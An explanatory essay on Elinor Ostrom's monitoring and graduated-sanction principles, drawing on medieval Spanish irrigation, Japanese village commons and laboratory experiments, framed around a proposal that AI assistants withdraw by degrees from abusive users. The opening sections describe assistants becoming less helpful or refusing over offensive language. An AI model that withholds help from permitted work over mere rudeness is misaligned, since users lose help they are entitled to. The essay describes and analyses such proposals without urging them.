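# Ostrom's monitoring and graduated sanctions as a model for how AI assistants withdraw from abusive users

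## What do Ostrom's principles and the AI scheme say?

Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) was an American political scientist who studied how farmers, fishers and villagers share water, fish and forests without using them up. She received the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes eight features shared by long-lasting arrangements for sharing such resources. Two of them are that someone who answers to the group checks whether people keep the rules, and that the penalties for breaking them start low and rise.

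*We Need Accountability in Human-AI Agent Relationships* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) proposes that when a user misbehaves, an AI assistant should pull back by degrees, rather than carry on as before or cut the user off at once. This looks similar to Ostrom's graduated sanctions, which makes her work an obvious place to look for guidance. But the resemblance may be superficial, since a village canal has many users and a chat usually has one.

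### Shared resources and the prediction of ruin

A common-pool resource is difficult or expensive to keep people out of, and whatever one person takes from it is no longer there for anyone else. An irrigation canal, for example, runs past dozens of fields, so guarding every metre would be expensive, and the water that one farmer diverts upstream never reaches the farmer below. The trouble arises only when a resource has both properties. A weather forecast is just as hard to withhold from people, but listeners do not use it up, so nobody has to ration it. Here, a commons means the resource together with the group that uses it and the rules that govern its use. Ostrom calls a person who takes units from the resource an "appropriator"; "user of the commons" means the same and is easier to read.

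The classic argument about such resources is Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain from it, while everybody shares the damage from the extra grazing. Suppose that ten herdsmen share the pasture, and that an extra cow earns its owner 1 and does 2 worth of damage to the pasture. The owner bears a tenth of that damage, 0.2, and comes out 0.8 ahead. The same is true for the others, but once all ten have added a cow, each has gained 1 and lost 2, though none of them was stupid or malicious. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. On Ostrom's reading, he thought that the herdsmen could not get out of the trap by themselves, so somebody outside had to impose a solution. He later narrowed the claim in his entry for Econlib's online encyclopedia, also titled *The Tragedy of the Commons*,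 where he wrote that an "unmanaged commons" inevitably ends in ruin, which leaves open who might manage it.

Ostrom replied that the users sometimes make and enforce the rules themselves. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she reviewed two decades of field research and reported that some users of common-pool resources, though not all, spend time and effort working out rules. They keep those rules as long as they believe that most of the others do, they watch one another, and they punish offenders even though doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Conventional economic theory gave no reason to expect any of this. Everyone benefits from a good rule whether or not they helped to write it, so a herdsman selfish enough to overgraze should also leave the rule-writing to others. Enforcement raises the same difficulty, because everyone also benefits when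 somebody else confronts a cheat.

Hardin was partly right, though. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom ran with the economists Roy Gardner and James Walker, people overharvested much as the theory predicts when they decided anonymously and could not communicate, but not when they could talk face to face.

### The eight principles

Ostrom began by looking for the particular rules that successful groups shared, and she did not find any. Groups that had lasted for generations had very different rules about who could take what, and when. She spent weeks rereading cases and redoing statistics, "thinking that I was a dope", before it occurred to her to move up a level and compare the general features of the arrangements. She then checked whether the failed cases had the same features, since a feature common to both would explain nothing. Eight survived. In plain words, and with the numbers she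 gave them in 1990, they are:

1. **Clear boundaries.** People know where the resource ends and who may take from it.
2. **Benefits in proportion to costs.** What users may take fits local conditions and matches what they put in.
3. **Collective choice.** Most of the people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. **Monitoring.** Those who check on the resource and its users are users themselves, or answer to them.
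5. **Graduated sanctions.** Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness or repetition of the offence.
6. **Conflict resolution.** Users and officials can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. **Recognition of the right to organise.** Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. **Nested layers.** Where the resource is part of a larger system, small units of government sit inside bigger ones.

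Ostrom later split principles 1, 2 and 4 into two parts each but kept the numbering. For instance, she separated the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource.

Principle 1 requires that people know where a boundary is, as well as that it be marked on a map. The Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala has well-drawn borders, but in one farming community in its buffer zone, almost 80 per cent of the farmers surveyed knew nothing about the reserve or where it ended. Principle 2 matters because when some people contribute little and take a lot, the others start to regard the rules as unjust and stop keeping them. Principle 7 matters in practice because if the state does not recognise a group's right to make rules, any member who loses a vote can call in the authorities against the rest, so the group has to get nearly everyone to agree before it can change anything.

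In Ostrom's account, the first five principles also depend on one another. People who have made the rules themselves are more willing to see them enforced. They trust a monitor who answers to them, and they tolerate a mild first penalty partly because it comes from neighbours under a rule that seems fair. The evidence comes from whole arrangements, so a graduated penalty borrowed without the other principles may not have the same effect.

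Ostrom's principles are regularities that she drew out of long-lasting cases. The irrigators and fishers did not have them in mind when they set up their systems. *Ostrom Design Principles*, from the Ostrom Workshop at Indiana University, adds that failed cases usually lack these features. But Ostrom doubted that any such list could be both necessary and sufficient for success. She claimed only that a group that meets most of the principles has better odds of surviving a shock, and that a group that meets none will probably fail fast. She also warned planners against using the list to build one-size-fits-all projects.

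Ostrom suggested turning each principle into a question instead. For principle 4, one would ask who is monitoring and whether they have the right incentives. For principle 5, one would ask whether a person who makes a small mistake gets enough of a warning to follow the rule in future, but not a grossly disproportionate penalty. Such questions can at least be asked about a setting she never studied.

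### The proposal for AI assistants

Benjamin Lange of LMU Munich, Geoff Keeling of Google, and Arianna Manzini and Amanda McCroskery of Google DeepMind published their scheme in October 2025. They start from human relationships, where a friend who hears you abuse a waiter may object or see less of you afterwards. They think an assistant's engagement should likewise depend on how the user behaves, and they describe three responses. In *distancing*, the assistant stays in the conversation but becomes more neutral, less interactive or less helpful. In *discouraging*, it gives corrective feedback or prompts the user to reflect. In *disengaging*, it refuses or ignores particular requests but does not close the chat. They say the assistant should generally begin with the gentler responses and escalate only when the violation is clear or the behaviour forms a pattern.

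Lange and colleagues "focus exclusively on accountability in dyadic relationships", meaning relationships between exactly two parties, here one user and one AI assistant. They set aside how to hold the technology's developers accountable, and their scheme gives no role to other users of the same assistant.

The paper proposing the AI scheme does not mention Ostrom or cite her work in its 16 references, so the comparison between the two is an outside analysis. The paper justifies a step-by-step response by arguing that people ought to respond to one another's faults in proportion, and it calls this rationale "normative rather than empirical". Ostrom derived graduated sanctions from studying which groups had lasted. A mismatch with her principles would therefore not refute the AI scheme, but her evidence would not support it either, and any supporting evidence would have to come from elsewhere.

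### Two things called abuse

"Abuse" of an AI assistant can mean insults aimed at the assistant itself, such as swearing at it, degrading it, or being persistently cruel to it for no purpose. It can also mean persistent requests for harmful material. Lange and colleagues consider both. They give offensive language as one example of conduct that calls for distancing, and elsewhere they imagine a user who wants a pornographic deepfake (a realistic fake image) of a real person, or advice on carrying out an acid attack. They also include users who neglect or endanger themselves, which is not abuse in either sense.

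Companies have not always distinguished abuse from harmful requests. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) announced that two Claude models could close a chat, so that the user can send no further messages in it. This is a stronger step than disengaging. Anthropic meant it for "persistently harmful or abusive user interactions", which covers both, but its examples were all requests for sexual content involving minors or for information that would enable large-scale violence or terrorism.

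A year later, Anthropic added a rule on abusive behaviour towards the models themselves. The rule appears in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), alongside rules on weapons, surveillance and other harmful uses, and took effect on 12 November 2026. It bars "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior", as quoted in Goa's *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (2026), and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and testing. According to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026), closing the conversation remains the main way of dealing with offenders, and the rule does not explicitly mention banning them. The exemption for frustration matters because rudeness to chatbots is common. Cawley's *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (2026) reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at one or insulted it, and presumably most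 of them were just annoyed.

Harmful requests and insults are worth separating because they hurt different people. The victim of a harmful request is usually someone outside the conversation, such as the person in a faked image, who doesn't know the chat is happening. Refusing such a request does some good even if the user learns nothing from it, because the assistant has withheld its help. An insult has already arrived by the time the assistant can respond, so the response can only affect what the user does next.

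It is also much less clear whom an insult harms. It may harm the assistant, or the people the user deals with elsewhere. Anthropic describes itself as "highly uncertain" about the moral status of its models, meaning whether they have interests that count for their own sake, and it developed the ability to close chats mainly as a precaution in case they do. Lange and colleagues worry that someone who abuses an assistant without consequence will come to treat such behaviour as normal and carry it over to people. Their list of risks covers the user, the user's relationships with other people, and third parties, but not the assistant. Anthropic and the four researchers could thus agree that an assistant should pull back from an insulting user but disagree about whom this protects.

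In Ostrom's cases, the people harmed by a violation usually had a say in enforcing the rules. A farmer who takes water out of turn takes it from the neighbours, and they, or someone who answers to them, watch the canal and impose the penalty. An AI assistant that refuses to help with an acid attack acts for a stranger. When it withdraws from a user who insults it, it may be protecting itself, people the user will meet later, or possibly nobody.

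In her eight principles, Ostrom also assumes a group whose members draw on the same resource, have a say in the rules, and can see what happens to those who break them. Which of the principles still have a counterpart when the only parties are one user and one assistant?

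## How did the commons Ostrom studied catch and punish rule-breakers?

Farmers on the irrigated plains of eastern Spain have shared canal water for centuries, and a farmer who wanted more than his share only had to open a gate during somebody else's turn. The town of Castellón's surviving books of fines for 1443 and 1486 show roughly how many farmers did this and how much they were fined. The historian Thomas Glick published details from these books, and Ostrom used his figures in *Governing the Commons* (1990) for her closest look at monitoring and punishment.

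### The fine books of Castellón

Guards patrolled the canals and fined offenders on the spot. The two books record 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486, more than one a day. Guards brought roughly two-thirds of the cases, and farmers accused one another in the other third. In 42 per cent of cases, a farmer had tried to get water he had no right to, for example by taking it out of turn or tampering with the barriers that directed it. In the rest, he had harmed others through a mistake or carelessness, for example by flooding a road or wasting water.

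About two-thirds of the offenders in a given year appear in the book only once. Of the others, 41 per cent appear twice, 25 per cent three times, 15 per cent four times, 8 per cent five times and 12 per cent more than five times. It follows that repeat offenders received about three-fifths of all the fines. In 1486 one man accused other people of theft five times and was himself accused of it thirteen times, mostly in a quarrel between two families.

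Each book covers a single year, so it cannot show whether a man who paid a fine one autumn stole water the next spring. Many of the one-time offenders had also only been careless, and would probably not have flooded the road again even without a fine. The books therefore do not establish that a small fine stopped two out of three offenders from reoffending.

The rules allowed large fines, but the actual ones were "a few pennies at the most", in Glick's words. They varied with the gravity of the offence, the state of the economy and probably the offender's means. The low fines are surprising because the syndic, the canal's chief official, kept two-thirds of each fine and the accuser kept the rest, so both would have earned more from larger ones.

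Ostrom used the books to estimate how often farmers stole water when they had the chance. Castellón had about 1,000 households. If the water came round about every two weeks, each household had about 25 chances a year to take some illegally, or 25,000 chances in total. The books contain roughly 200 thefts a year, which is eight for every thousand chances. The guards must have missed some, but even if the true number was four times as high, farmers took only about 3 per cent of their chances to steal, which Ostrom considered remarkable.

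The farmers' compliance looks less remarkable when measured by household, since the same 200 thefts amount to one for every five households in a year. Ostrom also estimated that about a third of the farmers had an encounter with a guard in any one year. Nobody can check the allowance for undetected thefts, because they left no record. Still, only a very large error would overturn the basic finding that most farmers left the gates alone most of the time, even though the fine for opening them was trivial.

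Glick, whom Ostrom quotes in an endnote, thought the irrigators kept fines low so that a farmer who badly needed more water could take it and pay. On this view, the fine worked partly as a price. Farmers who cheated seriously or defied the guard went before the king's court instead. Ostrom's own view, explained below, is that a small fine is a reminder to somebody who usually keeps the rules. A fine that the same man pays thirteen times has failed as a reminder but not as a price. The books of fines are consistent with either view.

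The fines are also better evidence that penalties started low than that they rose for repeat offenders. Fines rose with the seriousness of the offence, but Glick and Ostrom do not list previous offences among the reasons for the variation, so we do not know whether a man's fourth fine was larger than his first.

### Valencia's Thursday court

In Valencia, the River Turia feeds eight main canals. When water is short, as it usually is, it passes along each channel from farm to farm. A farmer opens his gate when the water arrives and takes as much as his crops need, but may not waste any. He can't know exactly when his turn will come, because that depends on how much the farmers ahead of him take. If he isn't ready, he has to wait for the next round. So farmers stay near their gates as their turn approaches, where they can easily watch the people ahead of them.

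The farmers on each canal elect a syndic, who must own and farm land the canal irrigates. He hires the ditch-riders who patrol the canal, levies fines, and decides who gets water first in a severe shortage. A farmer with a complaint about the syndic, a ditch-rider or a neighbour can take it to the Tribunal de las Aguas, or water court, which meets every Thursday outside Valencia's cathedral.

The judges are the syndics of seven canals. One of them presides and questions the parties and anyone else who may have useful information. There are no lawyers, but many onlookers attend. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision. The others decide immediately, applying that canal's own rules, and can order fines and damages. They record the verdict but not the proceedings.

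Disputes over water need to be settled before the crop dies. A court is also necessary because even simple rules leave room for argument. Ostrom gives the example of a rule that each irrigator must send one person for one day to help clean the canals. Farmers can disagree about whether a nine-year-old counts as a person, or whether four hours count as a day. If some farmers get away with sending children, the ones who send their strongest workers will feel cheated and stop sending them.

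Glick counted the public humiliation of a summons before the court as part of the punishment, and he suspected that Valencia punished offenders more severely than Castellón did because demand for water was greater there. Medieval irrigators were quick to fight over water, but according to Ostrom there was far less violence than one might have feared. *The Hydraulic Tensions and Disputes in the Valencian Country*, which covers the thirteenth to the eighteenth centuries, likewise found that disputes did not grow more frequent or intense in proportion to the shortage of water. It adds that new canals also eased some of the tension, so the relative peace was not due only to the courts and guards.

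Historians have since disputed part of Ostrom's account of Valencia. She described farmers who had met to make and revise their own rules for at least 550 years, and probably for close to 1,000. *Not only peasants* (2017) argues that the thirteenth-century Christian conquest broke this continuity, and that the irrigation communities included more than peasants and were subject to outside authority. For instance, when the Favara canal's community appointed three delegates in 1493, all three were knights and lords. Medieval law also made town governments responsible for ensuring that canal officials did their jobs.

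Peris-Albentosa (2015), in *Las huertas valencianas*, is less critical of Ostrom. He agrees that water users had a great deal of local autonomy, because the political authorities preferred to delegate control of the water rather than compete for it. But he too doubts that the communities were peasant democracies or that they stayed as stable as she believed.

This makes it less clear what it meant for a guard to be answerable to the users of the canal, though it doesn't change the number of fines at Castellón. If the users included the local lord, the guard may have been more answerable to him than to a smallholder.

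### Detectives and sake on Mount Fuji

Ostrom relied on the political scientist Margaret McKean's research for clear evidence of escalating penalties. McKean studied Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka, three Japanese villages north of Mount Fuji, where villagers held forest and grassland in common and took thatch, animal fodder and firewood from it. McKean (1992), in *Making the Commons Work*, describes how villages closed part of the land until the headman announced that a particular plant was ready to harvest. This made the land much easier to police, because anybody found there before opening day was breaking the rules, and nobody had to inspect what they had cut.

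In Hirano and Nagaike, young men called detectives patrolled the commons on horseback every day. In Hirano, the job went to families that could spare a son and a horse for a year, and it carried considerable prestige. In Nagaike, every eligible man took a turn. Yamanaka, the poorest of the three, had no detectives, but anyone could report an offender.

The penalties rose in steps:

1. The detectives took the offender's tools, his horse and whatever he had cut. He got the tools and the horse back by apologising and paying a fine, usually a bottle or two of sake, which the detectives were allowed to drink.
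2. If the offence was more serious or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of his household, his group of neighbouring households or his temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a larger fine.
3. If he still did not make amends, the village could ostracise him, first by cutting off social contact and then by refusing to do business with him. He could lose irrigation water and access to the commons.
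4. Finally, the village could banish him.

Villages very rarely had to go beyond the apologies. Across the three villages, McKean found only one case that ended in ostracism. A former headman cut grass on a day when the village had forbidden work. He had done no harm to the commons, and an apology would have settled the matter, but he insisted that the rules did not apply to him. The punishments escalated until he had to trade in distant towns and the village refused him even help with fires and funerals, which ostracised families normally still received. Other children threw stones at his children. When his house burned down, nobody helped put out the fire, and people said village officials had started it. The officials warned that anyone who had contact with the family would be ostracised as well. The ostracism lasted five or six years, and the family took four generations to live it down.

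The punishment escalated in this case because he refused to accept the rules, since the grass itself hardly mattered. The case also shows how badly the harshest sanctions can go wrong. The mild early steps affected mainly the offender, but ostracism punished his whole family, including children who had done nothing.

The detectives could be corrupted. In the weeks before opening day, impatient villagers broke the rules so often that the detectives collected more sake than they could drink and had to give some away. Some households sent their daughters to cut grass illegally, and detectives might overlook the offence in return for sexual favours. The villages expected detectives to be tempted, so they made them patrol in teams, where each man risked being reported by the others. They also rotated the job, so a man who was a detective one year would be watched by someone else the next.

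In Hirano, a detective on patrol found thirty people, including the heads of some of the leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises on a closed part of the commons. They thought that the headman had set opening day too late and that they would lose the whole crop if they waited. The usual penalties did not fit this offence. The detectives were outnumbered and outranked, so they could not handle the matter quietly and referred it to the village leadership, which ordered the thirty to donate to the village school.

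The thirty broke the rule because they objected to one decision, and McKean regards what they did as civil disobedience. By asking for a donation, the village upheld the rule without treating respected farmers as criminals, and the money went to something that benefited everyone. To use a penalty like this, someone has to judge whether a violation is a protest or a theft, and a fixed scale of fines doesn't allow for that judgment.

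Villagers also chose to overlook some offences. During the depression of the 1930s, almost everybody in Yamanaka broke the rules, sneaking out at night to cut trees larger than allowed or using forbidden tools. Witnesses kept quiet because they thought their neighbours were desperate and the emergency would pass. The offenders tried to limit what they took, and the commons survived. In the village of Shiwa, by contrast, a severe drought made breaking the irrigation dikes so tempting that all the adult men, including the regular water guards, patrolled together all night to watch one another. A single breach could have cost other farmers their crop. How much rule-breaking a commons can withstand therefore depends on how much harm each offence does.

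Well-designed penalties were not the only reason villagers kept the rules. Under the Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1600 to 1867, the state made groups of five to ten households jointly liable for one another's taxes and crimes. Villages had probably invented the arrangement themselves, but the state formalised it, and McKean has little doubt that it helped them enforce the rules of the commons. She adds that villages this small and close-knit could probably have made even a very badly designed scheme work. Even if, as Ostrom stresses, no outside authority took part in enforcing the rules day to day, households that had to answer to the state for their neighbours' behaviour had an extra reason to stop them breaking the rules.

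### Why anyone bothered to watch

Ostrom thought the users of these commons policed one another because doing so took less effort and benefited them more than economic theorists had assumed. Those theorists saw no reason for selfish people to do it. Monitoring was easy mainly because of how the rules worked. In the Spanish irrigation systems, a farmer waiting for his turn wants the man before him to stop on time, and that man wants to be sure the next farmer doesn't start early. Each watches the other to protect his own water, so monitoring takes no extra work. In Törbel, a Swiss village where families share summer pasture, a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to send up more cows than they can feed through the winter. Anyone who sends too many is easy to catch, because the village already counts the cows when they arrive to work out each family's share of the cheese.

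Monitors were also rewarded. The Japanese detectives got sake, the accuser at Castellón received a third of the fine, and the official who enforces the rule in Törbel keeps half. People who caught offenders gained respect as well. Such rewards might tempt a monitor to invent offences, but he was answerable to the people he watched. Users could dismiss a guard who was lazy or unfair. In Murcia, farmers on each section of a canal nominated its guards. A Valencian syndic who allocated water unfairly might have to defend himself in public, and could then lose his job. Since farmers watched the guards as well as each other, one negligent guard did not leave the canal unprotected.

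Finally, monitors gained information. To explain why it was valuable, Ostrom borrowed an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi, who had studied why people pay their taxes. Levi called paying taxes *quasi-voluntary compliance*, because most taxpayers pay without anybody forcing them to, but they know that the state punishes evaders it catches. In her account, people pay as long as they believe that the government is keeping its side of the bargain and that other taxpayers are paying too. They don't mind contributing, but they don't want to be "suckers" who pay while others cheat.

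Ostrom's farmers and villagers had to punish cheats themselves, without the ruler that Levi's taxpayers relied on. In Ostrom's account, punishment deters people who are tempted to break the rules and reassures those who keep them that they are not being exploited. The second effect, called *assurance* here, matters a good deal on a canal, where a farmer can see his immediate neighbours but not what is going on two kilometres upstream.

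A farmer who will keep the rules only if others do needs to know whether they are keeping them. On a real canal, somebody has to patrol to find out, though in many of the theoretical models Ostrom disputed, everybody already had this information. Catching a thief benefits everyone. A patrol that finds no thief is still useful to the farmer who made it, because he learns that the rules are holding and that he can safely go on keeping them. Earlier theorists had counted such a patrol as a pure loss to him.

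### Why the first penalty was small

Suppose a night's stolen water is worth 20 pennies to a farmer and the fine is 3. Even if the guards catch him every time, he comes out 17 pennies ahead. A farmer who cared only about money would steal whenever he could, so if most farmers at Castellón did not, something other than the fine must have stopped them. Japanese villages took away the offender's profit by confiscating whatever he had cut, but nobody can take back water that has already soaked into a field.

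Ostrom thought that small fines worked because most offenders were people who normally kept the rules. Take a farmer whose beans are dying and who opens his gate two days early. A guard catches him and fines him a few pennies. Several things happen as a result:

- **The theft stops.** If there is anything to return, the others may get it back.
- **The offender learns that the monitoring works.** If the guard caught him, he would probably catch a neighbour who tried the same thing. Being caught may therefore make him more confident that other people are keeping the rules, which gives him a reason to go back to keeping them himself.
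- **Everyone else finds out.** The guard will talk, and so will the neighbours. They learn that cheats get caught, and the offender's reputation now depends on how he behaves from here on.
- **He has little to resent.** A heavy fine for one lapse in a desperate week could turn a cooperative farmer into a bitter one, who might then see no reason to keep the rules at all.

The person imposing the penalty also has a reason of his own to be lenient, because his beans may be dying next year and he would want the same treatment then.

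If the same farmer steals repeatedly, this reasoning no longer applies, because he evidently didn't just slip once. His neighbours may also start to wonder why they should hold back when he doesn't. Ostrom expected monitors to respond by raising the penalty, both to stop him and to deter others from copying him. McKean similarly thinks that escalating penalties may have been important in controlling repeat offenders in Japan, because desperate people could hope to be forgiven once and malicious people knew they would face harsher penalties if they continued.

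A light first penalty is partly a way to find out what kind of offender someone is. A harsh one would punish the desperate and the malicious alike, before anyone could tell them apart. But starting with a light penalty only works if monitors recognise repeat offenders, which was easy in a village where families had farmed the same land for generations. Ostrom also noted that the people imposing these penalties knew a great deal about one another's circumstances.

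Her explanation is plausible, but most of it is an interpretation of why the arrangements lasted. The fine books record only offences and sums of money, so we can't learn from them whether a three-penny fine reassured the farmers of 1443 or whether a larger one would have made them bitter. The Japanese evidence is more direct, because McKean interviewed former detectives and other villagers who remembered the commons as far back as the 1920s. They could explain the purpose of each rule, usually as protecting the land and treating people fairly. But McKean warned that loyal villagers would be reluctant to talk about failures.

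### Five principles that work as a set

In Ostrom's account, the first five principles together lead each user to promise to keep the rules, except in a dire emergency, as long as the others do the same. This promise gives users a reason to check on one another. As long as they mostly find others following the rules, they have a reason to keep the promise.

Each principle supports some part of this loop. Clear boundaries (principle 1) let a monitor see who is entitled to be there, and without them the benefits of restraint may go to outsiders. Users have more reason to follow rules that fit local conditions (principle 2). As the thirty pole-cutters of Hirano show, even leading households may break a rule if they expect to lose their crop by following it. If users can change the rules (principle 3), they can correct such mistakes and choose rules that are easy to enforce. In Nagaike, for example,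 villagers had kept whatever winter fodder they managed to cut on opening day, and the rush to cut it grew with the number of horses. In 1923 the village switched to dividing the fodder equally, which removed the reason to race.

Monitoring (principle 4) then lets people see whether others are following the rules, and graduated sanctions (principle 5) bring rule-breakers back into compliance without driving them away. On this account, a mild penalty works because the other four principles have already made people mostly want to comply. Strangers who had no say in the rules and didn't care whether anyone else followed them would treat a three-penny fine as a low price for water.

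Ostrom first identified the principles in cases she had chosen because they had endured. Such cases can show that some long-lasting commons had low fines, but not how often groups with equally low fines collapsed. Later researchers therefore tested the principles on larger collections of successes and failures.

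## Do graduated sanctions make a commons last?

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, three researchers at Ostrom's own university, Indiana, ran one of the broadest of these tests in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They gathered 91 studies that bore on her principles, all published after her 1990 book. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and they kept the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The nine mainly theoretical studies had a median score of only 2, so much of the criticism of Ostrom came from theoretical arguments.

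An average score can't show which principles matter. The three researchers therefore also selected 77 cases, each about communities in one area that managed a shared resource. For each one, they recorded whether it was a long-term success or a clear failure, and whether each principle was present or absent. If a case study didn't cover a point or was ambiguous about it, they left that entry blank.

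The table gives their results for monitoring, sanctions and conflict resolution. Phi measures how closely two things go together, from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Feature | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are present (4) | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them (4) | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
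| Graduated sanctions (5) | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution (6) | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |

Of the commons with graduated sanctions, 65 per cent succeeded, compared with 25 per cent of those without. If sanctions and success were unrelated, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. But seven commons with graduated sanctions failed, and four without them succeeded.

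Graduated sanctions predict success less well than most of Ostrom's other principles. Cox and colleagues divided her eight principles into eleven parts, and graduated sanctions rank eighth in strength of association with success. Accountable monitors rank first. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference that accountability can make. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them out of household contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. By the end of the study, people there were starting to take too much timber. A system that copies Ostrom's graduated sanctions without accountable monitors therefore leaves out the part more strongly associated with success.

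Even the 40-point gap is hard to interpret. The comparison leaves out more than half of the 77 cases because the original study was unclear about either the sanctions or the outcome. Principle 5 also combines several conditions: offenders are likely to receive a penalty, the penalty is graduated, and the people who impose it are users or answer to them. A commons could fail this test because it had no penalties, because its fines were flat, or because outside officials imposed them, so the gap doesn't directly compare rising fines with flat ones.

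A community can also have graduated penalties without applying them strictly. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper. Only one applied them strictly, and that community was the one that managed its forest successfully.

### Separating one principle from the rest

Commons that have one of Ostrom's features often have others too, and this can make a feature look useful when it has no effect. Suppose that graduated sanctions do nothing and that all that matters is whether monitors answer to the users. Imagine 100 commons. Fifty have accountable monitors, and 90 per cent of those succeed. The other fifty don't, and only 20 per cent of those succeed. Suppose also that 40 of the first fifty happen to have graduated sanctions, but only 10 of the second fifty do. Then 38 of the 50 commons with graduated sanctions will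 succeed (76 per cent), against 17 of the 50 without them (34 per cent). This gap of 42 points is about the same as the real one, even though the sanctions in the example do nothing.

Cox and colleagues could not rule this out. So few case studies described every principle that they had to analyse each one separately.

The condition of a commons may also shape how its users monitor and punish, rather than the reverse. In a study of 95 community forests in India, which Cox and colleagues discuss, forests with guards were in worse condition than forests without them. The researchers concluded that villagers hired guards and imposed fines more often when their forest was already in trouble. Graduated sanctions could follow a similar pattern. Users of a prosperous commons can safely be lenient with a first offender, whereas users of one near collapse may punish everyone harshly or stop punishing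 altogether.

There is only weak evidence that researchers who admire Ostrom find her principles wherever they find success. Of the 91 studies, the 31 that did not mention the principles were, if anything, slightly more favourable to them, with an average of 3.97 against 3.60 for the 60 that set out to evaluate them.

### Talking and fining in the laboratory

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter decides which group gets which rules. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran a common-pool game in three versions for *Covenants with and without a Sword*, whose title comes from Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are but words. In the first version, participants could talk once or repeatedly but could not punish anyone. In the second, they could punish one another repeatedly but could not talk. In the third, they talked once and could then punish repeatedly.

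The people in Ostrom's experiments stopped overharvesting when they could talk face to face, even though nobody could enforce what they had agreed. Hobbes would have expected such agreements to fail. Ostrom and her colleagues concluded that people can govern themselves without an outside enforcer.

Later experiments have mostly supported the value of talking, but have given less support to punishment. Ostrom worked on one in which participants moved avatars around a screen to collect tokens. A news report summarized the result in its headline, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, noted that the games in which punishment had worked were unrealistically simple, since each extra unit brought the same benefit and the same cost. On a real pasture, the first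 few cows do little damage and the last few do a great deal. In a game with this feature, letting people punish one another did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk, and letting them talk was much more effective.

*Can Communities Govern Themselves?* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which herders in Inner Mongolia made repeated grazing decisions on a virtual pasture. Some received a bonus for staying below a threshold, some paid a fine for exceeding it, and some could talk and make voluntary pledges, with no money at stake. A control group got none of these. All three measures protected the grass about equally well, but only the herders who talked became more confident that the others would cooperate. In that group, 81 per cent chose light grazing, and they kept their pledges.

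In the Inner Mongolia experiment, the fines changed what herders did but not what they believed about their neighbours. This is some evidence against Ostrom's idea that penalties also reassure the people who keep the rules. But the experimenters set these fines, and a fine from a neighbour might be more reassuring because it shows that someone in the community cares enough to enforce the rule.

Punishment does better in some anonymous games. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 2006 experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. Participants played in groups of twelve for thirty rounds. Each round, they chose a version of the game with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of their 20 tokens to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally.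 Everyone then got another 20 tokens, which players in the version with sanctions could spend on punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on reward gave its target one.

By the last round, most players in every city had chosen sanctions. Their average contribution to the pot ranged from 10.7 tokens in Valencia to 19.8 in Zurich, while players without sanctions never averaged more than 3.4. The result met all the researchers' criteria for a successful replication in five cities and was weaker in Oxford and Warsaw.

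In Oxford, punishment used up most of what players gained by cooperating. Players under sanctions contributed 14.4 tokens on average, which should have left each of them with about 48.6 at the end of the round. They finished with 42.6, only slightly more than the 41.3 of those who played without sanctions. They lost the other six tokens to punishments and the fees for imposing them.

This game could not test graduated sanctions that rise with repeated cheating. The screen listed the players in a new random order every round, so nobody could recognise a person who had cheated before.

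Van Klingeren and Buskens's *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (2023) is the experiment that comes closest to testing principle 5 by itself. They compared graduated penalties, which depended on a player's past violations, with strict penalties, which did not. Graduated penalties worked better in the long term, as Ostrom would have predicted, but the long term here means the later rounds of a laboratory game, whereas her commons lasted for generations. By contrast, in the computer simulation in Shimao and Nakamaru's *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (2013), strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment when individuals interacted mainly with their neighbours.

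Van Klingeren and Buskens also varied whether participants chose the type of penalty or the experimenters imposed it, and found partial support for letting participants choose. Marcin, Robalo and Tausch (2019), in *Institutional Endogeneity and Third-party Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, give a clearer reason why choice might matter. In their game, an outsider punished players, who responded more strongly to punishment when they had voted for the arrangement, so milder punishment was enough to reach a given level of cooperation. Groups that had voted for it were no better off overall, because harsher punishment kept cooperation high where the experimenters had imposed the system. Still, the stronger response supports Ostrom's view that low fines work partly because people had a say in the rules.

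People may also need to learn how to punish well. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes a simulated foraging game played by groups of students. Some groups received guidance, based on what the paper calls Ostrom's restorative justice principle, that encouraged them to discuss openly what their enforcement was for. The guidance helped inexperienced groups design better enforcement systems.

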